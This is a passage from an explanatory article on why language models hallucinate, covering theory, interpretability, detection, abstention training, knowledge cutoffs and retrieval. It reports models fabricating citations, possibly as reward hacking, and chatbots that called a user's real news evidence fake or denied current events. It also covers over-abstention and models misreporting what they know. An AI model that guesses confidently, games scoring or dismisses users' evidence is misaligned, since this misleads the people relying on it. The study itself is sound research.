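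Few other kinds of unfamiliar input can be converted into a more familiar form with exactly the same content. But about 5% of the faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly single bytes and very short strings, have no alternative spelling. In tests of question answering, text copying and code completion, replacing faulty tokens with alternative spellings raised average accuracy on inputs that contained them from 45% to 68%. Developers also have to rebuild the table after any further training, which took up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

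Byte-level models process the raw bytes of text instead of using a learned vocabulary. There are only 256 possible bytes, and UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses 243 of them, so a large training set can easily include all 243. These models are slower because the same text becomes a much longer sequence, and most developers still use tokenizers. Using bytes also wouldn't help with a name that never appeared as a whole in training, even if all its pieces did.

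## Names a language model does not know

Researchers at Anthropic invented a person named Michael Batkin, so language models have learned nothing about him, although the tokens in his name are common in their training data. In March 2025, the researchers reported giving Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, without the formatting that marks a conversation with a user. The model completed the sentence with "pickleball" and added a short description of the game.

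Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Untrained tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" often make a model write obvious nonsense, but the sentence about Batkin reads like any other sentence about an athlete.

### Why pretraining produces a guess

Next-token prediction rewards guessing. Suppose that sentences about obscure athletes in the training text name football half the time, tennis 30% of the time and golf 20%. A model with no other information about an athlete minimizes its average loss by giving the sports exactly these probabilities, for a loss of about 1.03 nats per sentence. If it instead put half its probability on an admission of ignorance and halved the probability of each sport, its loss would rise to about 1.72, because the training sentences hardly ever admit ignorance. A model that generates text by sampling from the original probabilities therefore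 names one of the three sports. About 38% of its guesses will be right, and they look no different from the wrong ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes. They compare writing statements with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. In that task, half the statements come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the task if it accepts a statement x whenever p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for x and |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

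err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_class is how often it misclassifies a statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability that the training distribution gives them.

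The inequality comes from counting the errors that the model accepts and the valid statements that it rejects. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors the model accepts is smaller than its chance of generating one of them. When the model rejects valid statements, calibration requires it to put about as much total probability on rejected statements as the training distribution does. Rejected valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the remainder is on errors.

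For the birthdays of people missing from the training data, a model can do no better than chance at the classification task, and each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The lower bound on the error rate is then 2 × 50% − 0.3% − δ, so a calibrated model that states such birthdays is wrong almost every time. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would lower the loss, and the optimiser would normally have made that change already.

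### Facts that appear once

How often this happens depends on how many facts the training data lacks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how much is missing with a statistic that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten statements appear exactly once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Turing's method therefore estimates a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. The errors occur on those new people rather than on the two obscure ones, whose birthdays the model may have memorised.

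The 2025 paper extends the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. Take 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model is wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guarantee falls below 8%. With 10,000 there is no guarantee at all. The simple version of the result, that 20% of facts appearing once means at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for very large collections. For those it can hardly be improved, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose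 error rate is close to s.

The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This assumption suits birthdays, but a person's native language is partly predictable from their name, so a model can hallucinate less often than the bound on such questions. *Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the 2023 version, including the assumption that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. Without a further assumption, the bound also stops limiting the hallucination rate once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Innovation* separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often it must. The first claim is weak, since a model that gives every string some probability will occasionally produce a false one. The argument relies mainly on the claim about frequency,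 which depends on the assumptions.

The bound applies to base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated as a model of text, but a chatbot doesn't have to be a good one. Developers can fine-tune a model to make fewer false statements, with some loss of calibration, so the theorem does not explain why finished chatbots still guess.

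### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.05 points to the score on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a mediocre answer containing a hallucination.

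*Why language models hallucinate*, an OpenAI web post with the same title as the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned one point, each wrong answer lost one and abstentions scored zero, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

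Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Letting the model look things up does not by itself remove the incentive to guess, since retrieval has errors and a guess can still gain points when the search finds nothing.

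This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two in an experiment. Naboulsi put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical literature to twelve versions of open-weight models, from base models to fully trained chatbots. Training after the base stage raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later versions but lowered it in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects.

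But Naboulsi predicted, before collecting any data, that the later training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and this did not happen. A model that has simply learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations, including false ones, when asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that rewards causing the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training.

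*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better benchmarks cannot solve the problem, because a language model has "no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding" and so cannot determine when to abstain. Researchers have had evidence since 2024 that models contain at least part of such a mechanism.

### Inside the model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete statements about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

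They then examined the model's internal numbers at the last token of each name, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a list of internal numbers x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

Here b is a constant, the dⱼ are the directions, and nearly all the aⱼ are zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature and say it is active when its aⱼ is above zero. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature as the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known ones. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 85 points. To find general signals, they computed this score separately for each of the four kinds of entity and kept the features whose lowest score was highest.

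The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another on the originals. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

To find out whether the model uses these signals, the researchers changed them. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the internal numbers,

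x_new = x + α dⱼ

while the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly every question, and the same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

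The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, carry facts from the name's position to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Those heads gave less weight to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" feature reduced the weight even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, although the refusals come from the chat model. Apparently, pretraining produced a familiarity signal as a by-product of predicting text, and fine-tuning then connected it to refusal. This counts against the claim that models have no such mechanism. But a model's answers do not necessarily reflect this signal. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes".

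### A default refusal, and how it fails

The Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that refusal was the default. Asked in an ordinary conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said that it could find no record of him. It does this in roughly four steps:

1. The format of a conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
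2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the first group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activates features for that person, and these activate "known answer" features.
4. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model says "Basketball".

When the researchers raised the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model's answer sometimes began with a word such as "Hypothetical". Raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

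This design can fail when the model recognises a person but lacks the particular fact requested. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they blocked the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

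A signal like this works best for names that are completely unfamiliar to the model. It is least useful for moderately well-known people, because the model recognises the name but has learned few facts about the person. *Incentives or Ontology?* is partly right, because the known-name features do not show whether the model has support for the particular claim it is about to make.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched the chat version of an earlier Gemma model for features that predict mistakes on the questions it did answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 73.2%. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

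### Comparing ten answers

Users of a closed model cannot inspect its features, but they can ask it the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and measure how much they differ in meaning. A language model sorts the answers into groups, putting two together if each implies the other, so "He plays golf" and "Golf is his sport" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is

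SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. When the model's own probabilities are unavailable, the share of the sampled answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose that, of ten answers about an unknown athlete, four name tennis, three basketball, two golf and one chess. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

If all ten answers are basketball, the semantic entropy is 0, even if each is worded differently. Counting wordings instead of meanings would give them the maximum score of 2.30, and the user would get a false alarm.

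Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for an entropy based on exact wording. A supervised detector, trained on examples of the model's right and wrong answers, reached 68.7% and got worse when the new questions came from a different collection. Semantic entropy requires no such examples, which is useful when the unfamiliar questions can't be predicted.

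Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Farquhar and colleagues showed the model several of its own answers, asked whether the most likely one was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. This method had an AUROC of 69.8%, but it improved with model size, so it may work better in today's larger models. Further training can also distort confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but reinforcement learning weakened the match.

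Semantic entropy also did better than direct questioning on biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but are otherwise little known. The researchers had GPT-4 write the biographies, split them into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions and compared the model's repeated answers.

Sorting answers by meaning can go wrong. When the question was when a television service launched, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable error.

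Neither method can catch an error that the model makes every time, because both compare the model's output only with more output from the same model. If all ten samples credited Karpathy with the same ImageNet paper, the semantic entropy would be 0, as it would be for a fact the model has learned well. Asking the model for its confidence may not help either, because the association that produces the wrong answer can also lead the model to judge that answer true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. Semantic entropy does not detect repeated misconceptions from the training data or systematic failures of reasoning, and finding those requires a source of information other than the model.

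### Training models to abstain

The 2023 experiments in which networks drifted towards a constant output did not cover models that write text. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, took up that case with Llama 2 7B and found a similar drift, but towards a different default. On unfamiliar questions, a fine-tuned model falls back on the kind of response that accompanied unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. They describe this default as the best blind guess,

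P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, sᵢ is the target for each one and L is the loss. P cannot depend on the question, because the model has no useful information about it.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. For unfamiliar questions, they set the target answer to B half the time and C the other half. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to choosing between B and C at random.

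The same effect can teach a model to abstain. Using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Kang and colleagues sampled twelve answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then fine-tuned three models:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question, including unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions it gave mostly wrong answers.
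- The second learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions. It said this more and more often as new questions became less familiar.
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions. Its rate of abstaining did not depend on familiarity.

The first result means that fine-tuning on correct facts can teach a model to make things up. If the model has no information about a fact, a training example about it mainly teaches the model to answer confidently anyway. The second and third models differ in a way that shows it matters which examples are labeled "I don't know", as well as how many. Which examples should get that label depends on what a particular model learned in pretraining, so examples made for one model may not suit another.

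Rewards work in the same way. Kang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, giving it +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when abstaining scored 0. In the second case, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, where p is the chance of being right, so p must be above 60%. This is close to the experiment that Naboulsi calls for, although it used trivia questions instead of citations, and it supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that scoring can produce guessing. It does not establish how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from scoring.

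Longer texts are harder, because the model should leave out only the details it does not know. Developers can train a reward model to score each claim, but a reward model can also hallucinate. If it gives high scores to claims it cannot judge, training encourages the language model to make things up. Kang and colleagues trained a more cautious reward model on text generated by the same pretrained model that they were fine-tuning. This text was mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. In biographies, the average share of claims that were true was 47% with ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with a standard reward model and 64% with the cautious one. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

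### The cost of abstaining

A model that declines to answer when its confidence is below 60% withholds some correct answers. On 100 questions where it has an even chance of being right, it withholds about 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones. If its signal for unfamiliar names is inaccurate, it also declines questions it would almost certainly have answered correctly.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, found signs of this drawback in released models. They recombined parts of real names to create 62,411 non-existent terms, events and works, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", and discarded any that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six widely used open models treated an invented concept as real in 33.4% of cases when asked what it meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The wording of a question therefore affects whether a model uses whatever signal it has,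 and people seldom ask whether something exists before asking what it means.

The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some of their apparent caution was a general tendency to decline to answer, as with the third of Kang and colleagues' trivia models.

### Error rates in late 2026

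*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. A model that gets as many questions right as wrong scores 0. The benchmark launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the best models at the time scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it.

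By early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out earlier questions that had become too easy. It scored 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The difference between the two figures implies that it answered about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

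Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Fable 5.2's rate is about 12/21, or 57%, so it guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, was close behind at 8%. A low rate is therefore not evidence of wide knowledge, since even a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

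Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. An imaginary model that gets 40% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would give 2.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2, but it would also give 39 fewer right ones. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

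## Language models and events after their training ended

Language models have little or no information about events that happened after their developers stopped collecting training data. The date when a model's training data ends is called its knowledge cutoff, and developers usually publish it. *Re-Search* (2026) lists August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4. Companies release a model months after its cutoff, and people then use it for months or years, so users ask nearly every question after the cutoff.

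### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Researchers can therefore test it on nearly a century of later events.

The researchers took almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how improbable each one was under the model. They used the next-token loss in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes so that long and short descriptions are comparable. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte means that a 100-byte description is about a thousand times less probable.

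Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On average, talkie gave unfamiliar material a lower likelihood, unlike the image models that gave house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training photographs. These averages over whole decades don't show that the score could identify a single later event, since an oddly worded sentence about 1890 may have a higher surprise score than a plain one about 1975.

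Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and working with numbers. The twin did much better on knowledge questions, but removing those that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from differences in subject matter and from badly scanned pages. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

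The researchers then tested similar models on Python, a programming language from 1991. Each prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. Models trained on pre-1931 text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though larger training runs slowly improved their results. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. The programming knowledge came from the prompt, but the model still had to work out which change would reverse the encoding.

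Some facts from after 1930 got into the training data despite the cutoff. Old documents can carry wrong dates or modern introductions, and the researchers' filter for anachronisms missed some of them. An earlier version with 7 billion weights clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-weight version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A correct answer about the 1940s could therefore come from leaked information instead of successful inference, and leaks may also have lowered the model's measured surprise at events of that period.

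Turning talkie into a chatbot introduced more modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge its replies and generate practice conversations. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles.

### Chatbots that denied the news

A current chatbot can reject facts about events after its training ended, even when a user supplies them. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy had a day's early access to Gemini 3, a Google model whose pretraining data ran only through 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), he told the model that the date was 17 November 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

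Karpathy then found that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised. This is his own account of one conversation, but it suggests that how a model receives evidence can affect whether it accepts that evidence. Some suspicion of pasted articles is reasonable, because a user can fabricate them, whereas search results come from outside the conversation. However, a model should not treat a date after its cutoff as evidence of a trick, because a model in public use will almost always encounter such dates.

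On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) describes how several chatbots answered questions about it that morning. The magazine used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those. Gemini reported the capture. Claude first replied that it had no information about such an event as of its cutoff in January 2025, then searched the web and summarised the morning's news with links to its sources. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also rejected the premise and stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

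The models in section 6 had a signal for unfamiliar names. Such a signal would have helped little here, because Maduro and Venezuela are both familiar and only the event was new. A model that has learned a great deal about Maduro as president can easily give a detailed but outdated answer.

### Cutoff or missing search?

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's training data stops at a cutoff date, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests, so the Tow Center concluded that the system had failed to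 start a search the first time.

The retest is not conclusive by itself, because there was more coverage by then and OpenAI could have adjusted how the system decides to search. Claude's reply is better evidence, because Claude also had a cutoff about a year before the event and received the question on the same morning, but it searched and answered correctly. ChatGPT's cutoff left it with no information about the capture, which led to a wrong answer because it did not search.

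Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Automated routing determines when to search, based on signals from the prompt and its context, and companies don't disclose exactly how it works. Routing can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged a question as "likely fraud", and the Tow Center said this meant the system devoted less computation to the answer. The Tow Center considers it a product defect when a chatbot fails to search for a plain question about current events, since the companies advertise up-to-date answers.

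In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested how often commercial models search when they should. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 200 on related general knowledge. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, and when it did, it answered 38 out of 39 correctly. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "Not enough information" 90 times, even though a search could have supplied the answer.

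Wording accounted for part of the difference. When a news question included a time clue such as "2025" or "recent", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98–99% of the time. Without one, they searched 77–82% of the time. Mistral Small searched 34% of the time with a clue and 2% without one. A system is therefore less likely to search if someone asks why a president was captured without mentioning that it happened today.

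The comparison between products is less reliable than the comparison between wordings. Mistral Small was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a programming error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving that instruction. The researchers also ran each question only once and could not measure Gemini's searches at all.

Searching every time would not fully solve the problem. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. For these questions, searching can bring in irrelevant material and make a model less likely to decline to answer.

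### Why a model misjudges its own date

The date when a model's knowledge ends would help a system decide whether to search, but the model's own estimate of that date is unreliable, partly because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose an event attracts 1,000 web pages in its first month and 100 in each month after that. If data collection stops at the end of December, an event from January of that year could have about 2,100 pages in the data, and one from mid-December only a few hundred. The data therefore covers the last months before the cutoff thinly, and a model can learn little about them.

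Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured training cutoffs from models' answers to questions. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week, choosing facts that were hard to predict. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then searched the scores, ordered by event date, for points where the average changed abruptly.

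The table compares the cutoff that each developer stated, the one the model gave when asked, and the dates where its performance dropped.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
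| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may reflect separate stages of training, such as a main stage with data up to early 2023 followed by smaller updates. But in their results, twelve models from nine developers had their first drop in February 2023, which would be a strange coincidence if each drop reflected one company's training schedule. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or a data source that many developers share, could produce the same pattern.

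The models also differed in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of them, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and attempted the rest.

A model's answer about the current year comes from a different part of its training than its knowledge of events. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the year in two ways. The first uses grammar. Given "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given "In 2040 there", with "will". The associative current year is the first year y for which

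p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

where p_y is the total probability of the verb forms in each group. Across 13 pretrained models, this year was within 0.85 years of the true end of the training data on average. The second method simply asks the model what year it is, using ten different wordings.

Answers to the direct question were much worse before fine-tuning. During the first stage of pretraining, two OLMo 2 models, whose data ends in 2023, gave years that averaged 2015 and 2016, and assigned only about 5% probability to the year they gave. Most text about "this year" comes from earlier years, so learning to predict text does little to make a model answer with the latest one. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models answered every wording of the question with 2023, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

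Chatbot developers often state the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 years. When asked the year directly, the models gave the stated one in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tense shifted to match it in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on conversations with altered years made the tense match the target year in only one of eight models. A chatbot can therefore give the right date and still use the wrong tense for recent years. The experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't establish that the same thing happened in Gemini 3.

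A model's claims about what it knows are also unreliable for individual facts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation and closing share prices. They gave models a few possible values for each fact and discounted questions a model could answer by repeating last month's figure. GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. A separate question let it choose "I know this value" or "I do not know this value" along with an answer. It claimed to know only 38% of the facts, but answered correctly for 61% of the facts it claimed not to know.

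That is not necessarily a contradiction, since a model with a vague memory of a share price could reasonably call its answer a guess and still pick correctly from four options. But claims of knowledge are a poor way to find the cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later.

The results for Llama also show that a model does not have a single cutoff. Its developer, Meta, gives the date as December 2023, but its performance on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions dropped in February and September 2023, and it was at chance on economic figures from more than two years before the stated date. News stories appear on many websites, while a particular month's exchange rate may appear on only a few, so a model can remember the main events of a year but not its statistics.

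Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date does not remove what it learned later. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume it was the month before each fact, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. An investor who tested the model on past markets could mistake recalled outcomes for forecasts.

### Retrieval

With retrieval, a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from information that was not in its training data, much as talkie wrote Python from examples in its prompt. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages and put them to six chatbots with web search. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right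 and GPT-5 got 85.0%.

When the researchers turned search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could still infer many answers from background knowledge and the wording. Open questions give fewer clues. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without search, correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about facts that had changed after its cutoff. In a one-day check by Suzgun and colleagues, removing the answer options lowered the chatbots' accuracy by about 16 points, even with search on.

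Finding the right page was the main difficulty. Of the 1,497 errors, 39% occurred because the search found nothing adequate, and another 33% because it found a related source with different details. One Hindi report put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but a chatbot relied on English sources, which gave 10–12%. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. In 8% of errors, a model used its own prior information or reasoning instead of the evidence it had found, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's articles.

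Live tests cannot easily show what a model does when the retrieved page is false. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, controlled the page directly. They took 3,629 questions about dated events and had a language model write three news-style passages of similar length for each:

- A true passage supports the correct answer.
- A false passage supports a plausible wrong answer that the researchers chose in advance.
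- An insufficient passage is on the same subject but does not contain the answer.

One question was whom Joe Biden picked to lead the US health department in December 2020. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage gives Julián Castro. Lai and Huang first posed each question without a passage, to check whether the model could already answer it. In the main test, they allowed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and instructed it to give the answer it believed correct if the two conflicted.

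About half the questions concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' cutoffs. The rest concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. The table gives results for the five models that answered both sets.

| Model | Adopted the false answer, older events | Adopted the false answer, later events | Correct on later events with no passage | Correct on later events with a true passage |
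|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 4.6% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 10.0% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 1.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 1.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 4.8% | 86.6% |

The last two columns show how well retrieval works when the passage is true. GPT-5.1 answered 87% of questions about later events correctly when given a true passage, up from almost none without one. But it gave the planted answer 92% of the time when the passage was false.

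### Nothing to check the passage against

A reader can judge a passage by how well it fits with what they already know. In terms of probability,

odds after reading = odds before reading × r

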